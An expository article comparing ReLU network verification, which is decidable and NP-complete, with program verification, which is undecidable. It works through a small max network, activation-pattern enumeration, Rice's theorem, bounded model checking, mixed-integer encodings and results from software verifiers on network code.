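# Decidability and NP-hardness of ReLU network verification compared with undecidable program verification

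## What is being asked of a network, and what of a program?

Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement on every input it may receive. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. In 1949, Alan Turing proved that a routine for computing factorials always halts and always returns the right number. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) starts from that proof and notes that program proofs still have the same structure, with a small lemma for each instruction and an argument that joins the lemmas. Researchers began verifying neural networks much later. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of networks from a family of 45 built for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system.

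Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it meets its specification. An algorithm can decide this for a large class of neural networks, but the problem is NP-complete, which means, roughly, that every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Both results depend on the exact definitions of the program or network and of the question asked about it.

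### ReLU networks

A feedforward neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers, built up in layers, with values running from input to output and never back. Each neuron in a hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the result. The ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the activation function max(0, x). A neuron that passes its sum on unchanged is active; a neuron that outputs zero because its sum is negative is inactive. Katz and colleagues write the rule for layer i as

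V_i = ReLU(W_i · V_{i−1} + B_i)

where V_{i−1} holds the values of the layer before, W_i the weights and B_i the biases, and ReLU acts on each entry separately. The output layer usually omits the ReLU, so that outputs can be negative. The weights and biases are rational numbers. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, takes each as a numerator and a denominator in binary, which gives a network a finite description that an algorithm can read, and a definite size against which to measure the algorithm's running time.

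One small network will serve as the example throughout. It comes from Hertrich, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks*, and has two inputs, three hidden neurons and no biases:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)

The network computes max(x1, x2). ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) always equals x2, since at most one of the two terms is nonzero. The output is therefore ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, which equals x1 when x1 is larger and x2 otherwise. On the input (0.9, 0.4), the hidden neurons output 0.5, 0.4 and 0, and the network returns 0.9. On (0.3, 0.8), they output 0, 0.8 and 0, and it returns 0.8. Carrying x2 through the hidden layer takes two neurons because a single ReLU would output 0 whenever x2 was negative.

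The graph of this function consists of two flat pieces that meet along the line x1 = x2. The graph of every ReLU network is made of flat pieces, usually far more than two. Hertrich and colleagues explain that the function a network computes is continuous, and that the input space can be divided into finitely many polyhedra so that the function is linear (up to a constant) on each.

A reader can see what a network does when it has three neurons and simple weights. Bollig compares such a network with one of the same shape that has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.03, and a bias of 0.07 on the output. The second network returns 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93). It seems to approximate the maximum of its two inputs, but three samples are not enough to determine how large the error is on other inputs.

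### Two questions about a specification

A specification consists of a set of allowed inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, each described by linear inequalities. For the max network, let the allowed inputs be the unit square, 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, and let any output above 1 be unsafe.

The *reachability query* asks whether some allowed input produces an unsafe output. The *safety question* asks whether every allowed input avoids the unsafe outputs. With N for the network, X for the allowed inputs and U for the unsafe outputs:

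- reachability query: is there an x in X with N(x) in U?
- safety question: does every x in X have N(x) outside U?

The reachability query and the safety question always have opposite answers. For the max network, the reachability answer is no and the safety answer is yes, because the larger of two numbers that are at most 1 is also at most 1. Bollig's untidy network fails the same specification. On (1, 0), its hidden neurons output 0.33, 0 and 1.03, and the result is about 1.148. Such an input is a counterexample, and finding one answers both questions. If the specification made y ≥ 1 unsafe instead of y > 1, the max network would fail too, because it returns exactly 1 on (1, 0).

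A network can pass a specification of this kind and still be far from correct. For example, a network that returned 0 on every input would pass the one above. Nobody can fully specify correctness for the tasks that people train networks to do. Nobody can define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a dog, for instance, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network. But people can write down necessary conditions for correctness. Albarghouthi describes one for the collision-avoidance networks, which choose the action with the lowest score. If an intruder is more than 55,947 feet away and moving slowly while the aircraft itself flies fast, the score for "do nothing" must stay below 1,500. The matching reachability query is whether any encounter within those limits produces a score of 1,500 or more.

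### Robustness as a safety question

Researchers have studied robustness more than any other condition. A classifier gives each label a score and picks the label with the highest. It is locally robust at an input c if its choice stays the same whenever each coordinate of c changes by at most some small amount ε. Albarghouthi's example is an image of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, each a number from 0 to 1, and ε = 0.1. The allowed inputs are all images x with |x_i − c_i| ≤ 0.1 for every pixel i. They form a box in 784 dimensions, which 1,568 linear inequalities describe. Because each pixel can change independently, the box contains infinitely many speckled copies of the digit as well as slightly brighter and darker ones.

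Suppose the digit is a 7. An output is unsafe if some other digit scores at least as high as the 7. The set of unsafe outputs is a union of nine regions, one for each rival digit, and no single system of inequalities describes it. A verifier can run nine reachability queries, one per region. Alternatively, it can extend the network with stacked copies of the max network, which compute the highest rival score, and a last neuron that subtracts the score of the 7. It then needs only one query to check whether the result can be 0 or more. Many classifiers end with a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities and is not piecewise linear. Because softmax keeps the scores in the same order, the verifier can check the scores before the softmax instead.

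The choice of distance also affects whether the constraints on the input are linear. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) explain in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that bounding the largest change in any coordinate, or the sum of the changes, gives linear constraints. A bound on ordinary Euclidean distance would give a ball, which finitely many linear inequalities cannot describe. The field's tools also use boxes, which come from bounding the largest change in any coordinate. According to Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, problems are given as a box of inputs and a region of wrong decisions both in VNN-LIB, a common language for such problems, and in VNN-COMP, the competition for network verifiers.

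### The same questions about a program

For a program, a *precondition* plays the part of the allowed inputs. It is a statement about the variables before the program starts. An *assertion* is a statement that must be true when execution reaches it. Here is a version of Turing's factorial routine with both:

```
assume n ≥ 0          (n a whole number)
r ← 1
i ← 1
while i ≤ n:
    r ← r · i
    i ← i + 1
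assert r ≥ n
```

With n = 4, the loop runs four times and r ends at 24. The assertion holds for every n ≥ 0 because n! is always at least n. If the assertion were r > n instead, the program would be unsafe, with n = 1 as a counterexample.

| | ReLU network | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed inputs | Linear inequalities, such as the unit square | The precondition, such as n ≥ 0 |
| Violation | An unsafe output, such as y > 1 | A false assertion, such as r < n at the end |
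| Reachability query | Does some allowed input give an unsafe output? | Does some allowed input lead to a false assertion? |
| Safety question | Does every allowed input avoid the unsafe outputs? | Is the assertion true whenever a run from an allowed input reaches it? |
| Length of the computation | The number of layers, the same for every input | Varies with the input and may have no limit |

A program that loops forever before reaching its assertion never violates it. Proving that the program halts is a separate task, which Turing also carried out for his routine. A feedforward network needs no such proof, because every input produces an output after the same number of layers.

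### Measures of difficulty

In complexity theory, a problem is a family of yes-or-no questions, each called an instance. The problem is *decidable* if one algorithm halts with the right answer on every instance. Whether a whole number is prime is decidable, because trial division settles it for any number. Whether a program halts is undecidable, which means that no single method works for all programs. It is still possible to prove that a particular program halts, as Turing did.

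Decidable problems are usually divided by whether they can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that some fixed power of the instance's length bounds the number of steps. *NP* contains the problems whose yes-answers have certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. An example is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Such an assignment is the certificate, and a computer can check it quickly even when it is hard to find. *coNP* contains the problems whose no-answers have such certificates. Whether a formula is true under *every* assignment is a coNP problem, since a single assignment that makes it false proves the answer is no.

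A *reduction* translates instances of one problem into instances of another so that the answer stays the same. For example, the extended digit network above turns a question about the label into a reachability query. If the reduction is fast, any fast method for the second problem also gives a fast method for the first. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe that none exists. *coNP-complete* is defined the same way for coNP. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) note in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that a problem is coNP-complete exactly when the problem with yes and no swapped is NP-complete.

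Papers use the word "verification" for different questions. *MUC-G4* (2025) defines it as showing that every input with property P yields an output with property Q, which is the safety question. Froese and colleagues define it the same way and therefore call it coNP-hard. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) asks whether some input satisfies P and produces an output satisfying Q, and Bournez and colleagues also ask whether an input exists. Both describe verification as NP-complete, which is correct for the question they define. Katz and colleagues call verifying even simple properties "an NP-complete problem", although their paper's main results are proofs that properties hold for all inputs. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, avoid the ambiguity by calling the problem REACH, but they describe the outputs to be reached as "valid",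 so anyone checking for unsafe outputs has to specify the unsafe set as the valid one.

The reachability query is NP-complete and the safety question is coNP-complete. A method that always answers one also answers the other in the same running time, but the distinction matters for evidence. Anyone can confirm that a network is unsafe by running it on a counterexample, whereas there is no known type of certificate for safe networks that is always short.

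### Sound and complete verifiers

A *verifier* is a program that takes a system and a specification and reports "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". It is *sound* if it never reports "safe" for an unsafe system. Interval arithmetic, which passes ranges instead of single numbers through the network, gives a sound verifier. On the unit square, it bounds ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2) between 0 and 1 and finds that ReLU(−x2) is 0, so it bounds y between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but do not rule out an output above 1, so the verifier has to report "unknown" even though the network is safe. Interval arithmetic does not account for the fact that ReLU(x1 − x2) can equal 1 only when x2 is 0.

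A verifier is *complete* if it is sound and, given enough time, settles every instance. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that always reported "unknown" would be sound. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the one in "NP-complete". A verifier that splits the max network into cases does better than intervals, because the output is x1 where x1 ≥ x2 and x2 where x1 < x2, and neither can exceed 1 on the unit square. A verifier that does this for every neuron whose state is uncertain, and examines every combination, is complete. Definitions vary slightly. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound algorithm to produce only genuine counterexamples, which Liu and colleagues treat as part of completeness.

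Complete verifiers exist for ReLU networks but cannot exist for programs whose memory has no fixed limit. Sälzer and Lange attribute this difference to what happens between input and output. The path to a bad state in a program can be of any length, whereas a network's layers fix the length, and the difficulty comes from the width of the continuous space that the values pass through. All known complete verifiers for ReLU networks take exponential time in the worst case.

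## Why is one question undecidable and the other decidable?

### The halting problem

Turing proved that the factorial routine halts, but thirteen years earlier, in *On Computable Numbers* (1936), he had proved that no general method can settle such questions for every routine. The machines in that paper print the binary digits of a real number, so a machine that works properly never stops. Turing called a machine circular if it prints only finitely many digits and circle-free otherwise, and he showed that no machine can sort all machines into these two kinds. Textbooks now present the result using the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program halts on a given input. The name probably comes from the logician Martin Davis, who was using it in lectures by 1952.

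The proof is short. Suppose somebody had written a program halts(p, x) that always returns the right answer to whether program p halts on input x. A program is a piece of text, so a program can take any program as its input, including itself. It would then be easy to write this:

```
g(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop forever
    else:
        return 0
```

When `g` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts(g, g)` returns yes and returns 0 at once if `halts(g, g)` returns no. Either answer is wrong, so the program `halts` cannot exist.

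Assertion checking inherits the problem through a reduction. Take any program P and input x, delete any assertions inside P, and write

```
run P on x
assert false
```

Given a program P and an input x, we can build a new program that runs P on x and then executes an assertion that always fails. Execution reaches the assertion exactly when P halts on x, so a verifier that could decide reachability for every program would solve the halting problem. The new program takes no input, so the difficulty does not come from having too many inputs to check.

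If the inputs are whole numbers, we can search for a false assertion by running the program on input 0 for one step, then on inputs 0 and 1 for two steps each, and so on. This search eventually finds an input that leads to a false assertion if one exists, but otherwise it never ends.

### Rice's theorem

A program computes a partial function, which is defined only on the inputs for which the program halts. A property of programs is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial property that depends only on the function a program computes is undecidable.

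Rice's theorem, as originally stated in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953), concerns the set of values that a function produces. This is close to the reachability query, since it covers whether an unsafe value is in the set.

To see why the theorem holds, take the property "computes the factorial". For any P and x, write

```
t(n):
    run P on x
    return n!
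```

Given a program P and an input x, let t be the program that takes a number n, runs P on x, and then returns n! in its last line. If P halts on x, t computes the factorial. If P does not halt, t never returns anything. A method for recognising factorial programs would therefore solve the halting problem. The same argument works for any non-trivial property of what a program computes, as long as the never-halting program lacks that property. The last line is then replaced with a program that has it. If the never-halting program has the property, the argument applies to the opposite property instead. For example, the never-halting program satisfies "whenever the program halts on n, it returns at least n". If the last line is "return n − 1", t violates this property exactly when P halts on x.

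The theorem does not cover running time or properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop. Whether a program halts on input 5 within 1,000 steps is decidable, because we can run it for 1,000 steps and see whether it halts. The theorem also does not cover assertions in the middle of a program, since two programs can compute the same function while only one of them reaches a false assertion. However, the "assert false" construction shows directly that checking such assertions is also undecidable.

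Proofs about single programs also remain possible, and Rice remarked that special methods would exist for particular functions. Rice's theorem rules out only a verifier that gives the right answer for every program. It allows sound verifiers that sometimes report "unknown", and much of software verification depends on them.

Another way out is to restrict the programming language, but the most obvious restriction does not help. Since the proofs all use programs that may run forever, one might expect the problem to disappear for programs that always halt. Rice showed that it does not. His result still holds when every program halts on every input, and even for the primitive recursive functions, which are those that a program can compute using only loops whose number of passes is settled before they start. The following program shows how this can happen:

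```
t(n):
    repeat n times:
        carry out the next step of P on x
        if P has halted: return 1
    return 0
```

This program halts on every n, after at most n passes. Let 1 be the unsafe output. Some n produces it exactly when P halts on x, so no algorithm can answer the reachability query for all programs of this form. A feedforward network also halts on every input, but halting alone cannot explain why its reachability query is decidable.

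### Checking every activation pattern

A ReLU network allows only finitely many cases, and the limit on their number does not depend on the input. Each case is an *activation pattern*, which specifies which ReLUs are active and which are inactive on an input. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2^n patterns.

Once the pattern is fixed, the network's output is an affine function of its inputs, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. Each neuron in the first hidden layer computes such a function and passes it on if active, or passes on 0 if inactive. Each later layer takes weighted sums of affine functions, which are again affine. The pattern itself becomes a list of linear inequalities, with a sum of at least 0 for each active neuron and at most 0 for each inactive one. (A sum of exactly 0 fits both, but the neuron outputs 0 either way.) Together with the inequalities for the allowed inputs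 and the unsafe outputs, these form a *linear program*, a system of linear inequalities over real variables. Algorithms can solve linear programs in polynomial time, and Sälzer and Lange base their analysis of the reachability query on this step.

The whole procedure is then:

1. Choose an activation pattern that has not come up yet.
2. Write every neuron's sum, and the output, as an affine function of the inputs.
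3. Solve the linear program for the allowed inputs, the pattern and the unsafe outputs. If it has a solution, report "unsafe" and give the solution as a counterexample.
4. If no patterns remain, report "safe".

Every input has a pattern, so if an unsafe input exists, the procedure finds one when it reaches that input's pattern. Any solution it finds is a real counterexample, because the network follows the chosen pattern on that input. The procedure stops after at most 2^n linear programs, so it is a complete verifier.

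Linear programs normally allow only ≤ and ≥, so strict inequalities have to be tested indirectly. To test whether y > 1 is possible, the verifier can maximise y under the other constraints and check whether the result exceeds 1. Sälzer and Lange do something similar at the boundaries between the pieces of an activation function, where they add an extra variable to be minimised.

In the max network, y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2), there are three ReLUs and so 8 patterns. On the unit square x2 is never negative, so ReLU(x2) is active and ReLU(−x2) is inactive. This leaves 2 patterns. (The other 6 fit at most the edge where x2 = 0, which these 2 already cover.)

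- If ReLU(x1 − x2) is active, then x1 ≥ x2 and y = (x1 − x2) + x2 = x1. The constraints x1 ≤ 1 and x1 > 1 have no common solution.
- If ReLU(x1 − x2) is inactive, then x1 ≤ x2 and y = x2. The constraints x2 ≤ 1 and x2 > 1 have no common solution.

The network is therefore safe.

The method works equally well when the weights are hard to interpret. Bollig's untidy network, which seemed to approximate the maximum, computes

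y = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x1 + 0.2x2) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x1 + 1.13x2) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x1 − 1.03x2) + 0.07

On the unit square the sum in the first ReLU is never negative, and three patterns cover the whole square:

| Part of the square | Active ReLUs | Output y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 ≤ 0.088·x1 | first and third | 1.0783x1 − 0.9511x2 + 0.07 | 1.148 at (1, 0) |
| 0.088·x1 ≤ x2 ≤ x1 | all three | 0.9943x1 − 0.0019x2 + 0.07 | 1.064 at (1, 0.088) |
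| x1 ≤ x2 | first and second | −0.0048x1 + 0.9972x2 + 0.07 | 1.067 at (0, 1) |

Each pattern contains a counterexample to y ≤ 1. Subtracting the larger input from y in each row also shows that the network overestimates the maximum everywhere on the unit square, by between 0.062 and 0.148. The sample outputs could not establish the size of this error.

With three ReLUs, a person can check every activation pattern by hand. With 300 ReLUs there are 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90, too many for any computer to check. Sälzer and Lange point out that the query takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has.

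### The network as a formula

Bollig reaches decidability by another route, which covers more questions. *Linear real arithmetic* is a logical language whose formulas combine linear inequalities over the real numbers using "and", "or", "not", "there exists" and "for all". The statement y = ReLU(z) becomes

(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z)

A whole network becomes a formula made of such pieces, with a variable for each neuron's output. For the max network and the unit square, the reachability query is whether this sentence is true:

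```
there exist x1, x2, h1, h2, h3, y such that
    0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1  and  0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
    and h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)  and  h2 = ReLU(x2)  and  h3 = ReLU(−x2)
    and y = h1 + h2 − h3  and  y > 1
```

Choosing one side of each "or" amounts to choosing an activation pattern.

Linear real arithmetic is decidable, meaning that one algorithm can determine whether any given sentence in it is true. Bollig proves this with automata, which are simple machines with finitely many states. Each real number is written as an infinite string of binary digits, and an automaton reads the strings for several numbers in parallel. One automaton checks whether the third number is the sum of the other two by keeping track of the carry. Another checks whether two strings represent the same number, which is necessary because 6.5, for example, is both 110.1000… and 110.0111… in binary. Automata for more complicated formulas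 are built from simpler ones: "or" merges two automata, "not" replaces one with its complement, and "there exists" erases the string for one variable. The sentence is true exactly when the final automaton accepts some string, which an algorithm can check by searching the automaton's states.

This method can decide whether a ReLU network computes the maximum of its inputs everywhere, not only on the unit square. It can also decide whether two networks always choose the same label, or whether every possible output comes from some input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program computes the maximum of two numbers. The method can require a lot of computation because erasing a variable and then taking the complement can make an automaton exponentially larger.

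### What decidability depends on

Both methods rely on the network having no loops, a fixed number of variables, and only linear arithmetic and comparisons.

A single loop can be enough to lose decidability, even when the other operations are very simple. This program has three whole-number variables and only adds 1, subtracts 1 and makes comparisons:

```
line ← 1
while line ≠ 0:
    if line = 1:
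        a ← a + 1
        line ← 2
    else if line = 2:
        if b = 0:  line ← 0
        else:      b ← b − 1
                   line ← 1
assert false
```

This program adds b + 1 to a and then reaches the assertion. But Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that a longer list of numbered lines can simulate any program using only two counters, such as a and b. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every program of this form, whether it reaches the assertion. Verifying a network can become undecidable for the same reason if its output is fed back to it as input with no limit on the number of repetitions.

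The loop also removes the limit on the number of variables. Writing the program as a formula requires a new copy of a, b and line for each pass, because their values change. A thousand passes need about 3,000 variables. If the number of passes has no limit, no single formula covers all runs. The program t(n) above has this problem even though it always halts, because one can write it out for any particular n but not for all n at once. A network's formula has the same fixed set of variables whatever the input.

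The type of arithmetic matters as well. Here is a program with no loop and three variables:

```
assume x, y and z are integers
assert x³ + y³ + z³ ≠ 42
```

The program is unsafe, but Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found a counterexample only in 2019, and its numbers have 17 digits each. No algorithm can settle all programs of this kind, because no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has an integer solution, as Yuri Matiyasevich finished proving in 1970. Multiplication alone does not make a theory undecidable. As Bollig recounts, Tarski showed that the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication is decidable. Presburger arithmetic, which has whole numbers with addition only, is also decidable, but adding multiplication makes it undecidable. A network over the real numbers could therefore multiply its inputs together and still have a decidable reachability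 query, but each case would no longer be a linear program.

Comparisons make the query hard. A network with the identity function instead of ReLU would have no comparisons and only one case, and Bollig notes that its reachability query reduces to a single linear program.

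## Is verifying a ReLU network the same as bounded model checking of a loop-free program?

In logical terms, verifying a ReLU network is the same as *bounded model checking* of a loop-free program. Bounded model checking turns every run up to a chosen length into one logical formula and uses a solver to check whether any of those runs violates the specification. This usually covers only part of what a program with loops can do, but it covers everything a ReLU network can do, because the network runs the same number of steps on every input. In practice, formulas from networks and formulas from ordinary programs put very different demands on a solver, and general software verifiers have so far done poorly on network code.

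### Unrolling a loop

Take the factorial routine again, with the assertion r ≥ n, and allow at most k = 2 passes through the loop. The first step is to replace the loop with two copies of its body, each behind the loop's test. The second is to give every assignment a fresh variable. The instruction r ← r · i cannot simply become the equation r = r · i, which holds only if r is 0 or i is 1. With fresh variables it becomes r2 = r1 · i1, which relates the value after the assignment to the values before it. The third step adds the precondition, the condition that the loop has finished, and the negation of the assertion:

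```
n ≥ 0
r1 = 1
i1 = 1
r2 = (if i1 ≤ n then r1 · i1 else r1)
i2 = (if i1 ≤ n then i1 + 1  else i1)
r3 = (if i2 ≤ n then r2 · i2 else r2)
i3 = (if i2 ≤ n then i2 + 1  else i2)
i3 > n
r3 < n
```

All the lines must hold at once. A solution is a run of at most two passes that ends with a false assertion.

The last step is to pass the formula to a solver. A SAT solver works only with variables that are true or false, so numbers must be encoded as strings of bits and multiplications as circuits. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver combines a SAT solver with procedures for arithmetic. In the search described in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017), the SAT solver sets one variable at a time, fills in any values those choices force, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. It also records new constraints implied by the old ones,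 which rule out other combinations later.

The formula above has no solution. The line i3 > n leaves n = 0, 1 or 2, for which r3 is 1, 1 and 2 respectively. If the assertion were r > n, the last line would be r3 ≤ n, and the solver would return n = 1 or n = 2 with the value of every intermediate variable, which would let a programmer replay the run.

This result does not cover n = 3. If the assertion were r < 1000, bounded model checking would find no violation for any k up to 6, since 6! is 720, but would find one at k = 7, since 7! is 5,040. "No bug up to k" proves a program safe only if no run needs more than k passes. A second query can test that by dropping the last two lines and checking instead whether i3 ≤ n is possible, meaning that some run has not finished after two passes. The solver would return n = 3 or more. If the precondition were 0 ≤ n ≤ 12, a bound of 12 would cover every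 run, and finding no violation would prove the program safe. With only n ≥ 0, no bound is enough, and a proof needs an invariant, a statement that every pass through the loop preserves.

### The max network as a program

Networks follow a precise sequence of instructions, as Bollig remarks, and the network that computes max(x1, x2) is a short program:

```
assume 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
a ← x1 − x2
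if a < 0:  a ← 0
b ← x2
if b < 0:  b ← 0
c ← −x2
if c < 0:  c ← 0
y ← a + b − c
assert y ≤ 1
```

There is nothing to unroll. With fresh variables and the negated assertion, the program becomes

```
0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1
0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
a1 = x1 − x2
a2 = (if a1 < 0 then 0 else a1)
b1 = x2
b2 = (if b1 < 0 then 0 else b1)
c1 = −x2
c2 = (if c1 < 0 then 0 else c1)
y  = a2 + b2 − c2
y > 1
```

This is the same sentence of linear real arithmetic that expressed the reachability query earlier, except that the variables have different names and the sums are on separate lines. It has no solution. Every run of the program satisfies every line except the last, so no run can satisfy the last line too, and the network is safe.

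C code for larger networks does contain loops. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes feedforward network code as free of loops, but its own routine for a neuron's weighted sum loops over the neuron's inputs. The code is still equivalent to a loop-free program, because the loop runs once per input and the number of inputs is fixed for a given network. A verifier can therefore unroll the loop exactly that many times and confirm that no run goes further.

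A verifier can also shorten the formula before solving it, by removing the conditional for any ReLU whose input cannot change sign. On the unit square, only x1 − x2 can change sign, so only the conditional for a2 remains. Sena and colleagues give a similar example with three ReLUs and two inputs that are each 0 or 1. The sums fed to the ReLUs range from −3 to 2, from 0 to 5 and from 0 to 4, so two of the three conditionals can be removed.

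### One ReLU as a mixed-integer constraint

Optimisation software offers another way to pose the same query. A *mixed-integer program* is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that interval arithmetic has bounded a neuron's sum s between l and u. If l is at least 0, the output h equals s, and if u is at most 0, h is 0. If l is negative and u positive, the neuron is *unstable*: as far as the bounds show, it may be active on some allowed inputs and inactive on others. It then needs a switch variable z, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

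```
h ≥ 0
h ≥ s
h ≤ u · z
h ≤ s − l · (1 − z)
```

When z = 1, the neuron is active. The fourth line becomes h ≤ s, which together with the second gives h = s, and the first then requires s ≥ 0. When z = 0, the neuron is inactive. The third line becomes h ≤ 0, which together with the first gives h = 0, and the second then requires s ≤ 0. In each case the remaining line only repeats one of the bounds on s.

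Solvers usually start by ignoring the requirement that z be a whole number and letting it take any value from 0 to 1. The third line then makes z at least h/u. Putting that value into the fourth line gives

h ≤ u · (s − l) / (u − l)

Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ s, this inequality defines a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. Ehlers uses the same three inequalities to approximate a ReLU without a switch variable.

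In the max network, only the sum x1 − x2 is unstable on the unit square, with l = −1 and u = 1. The relaxed problem allows h to be as large as (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Since y = h + x2, y can then reach (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which is 1.5 at the corner (1, 1). Interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 2. Neither bound is low enough to prove that y stays at or below 1, so the solver has to fix the switch and check the two activation patterns separately. The largest value of y is 1 in both.

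A network with m unstable neurons has m switches and up to 2^m ways to set them. The solver can skip many of these, because once it has fixed a few switches, the relaxed problem may already exclude the unsafe outputs. The number it can skip depends on the bounds l and u. If the bounds on x1 − x2 were −10 and 10, the encoding would still be correct, but the relaxed problem would allow y to reach 6. Ehlers therefore uses the linear program to tighten the bounds, minimising and then maximising the value of each neuron in turn.

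### Branches in programs and in networks

A ReLU is a branch, and an activation pattern is a path through the program. The inequalities that come with a pattern are what software engineers call a path condition. For both networks and ordinary code, a counterexample is an input that anyone can run.

The two problems are less alike in the size and shape of their formulas. A branch condition in ordinary code often depends on one or two variables, and much of the code may be irrelevant to the assertion being checked. In a fully connected network, every hidden neuron is a branch whose condition depends on every neuron in the previous layer. Each of the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Written as a program, one network has about 13,000 multiplications and 300 conditionals, and each conditional in the last hidden layer can depend on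 all those in earlier layers.

Sena and colleagues tested how well standard software verification techniques work on neural networks. They gave ESBMC, a bounded model checker for C, networks that classify iris flowers and small images of vowels, using 8-, 16- and 32-bit numbers, and switched one technique at a time on or off. Slicing, which deletes code that cannot affect the assertion, saved only a little time, probably because most neurons contribute to the output. Constant propagation, which computes in advance whatever does not depend on the input, saved none, because every input could vary. Without algebraic simplification of the formula, every query exhausted the machine's 128 gigabytes of memory. Adding bounds on the intermediate values from another program, Frama-C, made some queries up to a hundred times faster, but only where the network was safe. The reasons slicing and constant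 propagation helped so little also apply to ReLU networks, but the times do not, because the tested networks used smooth activation functions, which the researchers replaced with lookup tables.

The arithmetic also differs, because a ReLU network is defined over real numbers, whereas C code uses machine numbers with rounding. The two formulas therefore describe slightly different functions. Sena and colleagues give the example of ReLU(2x1 − 3x2) + ReLU(x1 + 4x2) on the input (0.749, 0.498), where the output must be at least 2.7. In real arithmetic the output is 2.745. With six binary digits after the point it is about 2.69, which violates the requirement. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar effect with 32-bit floating-point numbers. The activation function x/(1 + |x|) never decreases in real arithmetic, but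 in C its value drops from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

A proof about the real-valued network is therefore not a proof about the code. Manino and colleagues translated networks and specifications from the network verifiers' competition into C, including 208 specifications for which those verifiers had reported counterexamples. For 206 of them, a reported counterexample still violated the specification in the C version. This suggests that "unsafe" verdicts usually hold for the code, but it does not test the "safe" verdicts, where rounding could introduce a violation.

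### Software verifiers on network code

If a network is a loop-free program, an existing software verifier should be able to check it without changes. Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023) tested this in *NeuroCodeBench* with 32 networks and 607 specifications in C, some of them for single activation functions or mathematical functions. They ran six leading software verifiers for up to 900 seconds on each. All six returned many wrong verdicts relative to the number of correct ones. About half of the "unknown" results were timeouts on the larger networks.

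The second edition, which Manino, Farias and colleagues published in 2025 and updated in June 2026, has 912 programs and eight verifiers. The programs range from one activation function to networks with 170,000 parameters, and the correct answer is "safe" for 450 and "unsafe" for 462. The researchers knew most of these answers in advance, either from how they had built the program or from trying every possible input. For the safe programs from the competition, they relied on the network verifiers' answers. They also ensured that the undecidability of general programs did not affect the set. Each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program, and ran with the settings its developers chose for the 2024 software verification competition.

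| Verifier | Correct | Wrongly "safe" | Wrongly "unsafe" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, a verifier was right on 11% of the programs and wrong on 3%. CBMC, another bounded model checker, looks best, but 305 of its 371 correct verdicts were "unsafe". Of the 450 safe programs, it proved 66 safe and wrongly called 121 unsafe. A user can catch these false alarms by running the counterexamples. PeSCo's ten errors are more serious because they are wrong "safe" verdicts, which have no counterexample to run.

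Many of the errors come from how the verifiers handle C's mathematical library and have little to do with networks. CBMC treats the result of most calls to the library as an arbitrary number, sometimes within a sensible range, so it reports violations that cannot happen. When Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for those functions, CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5. The number of correct verdicts barely changed.

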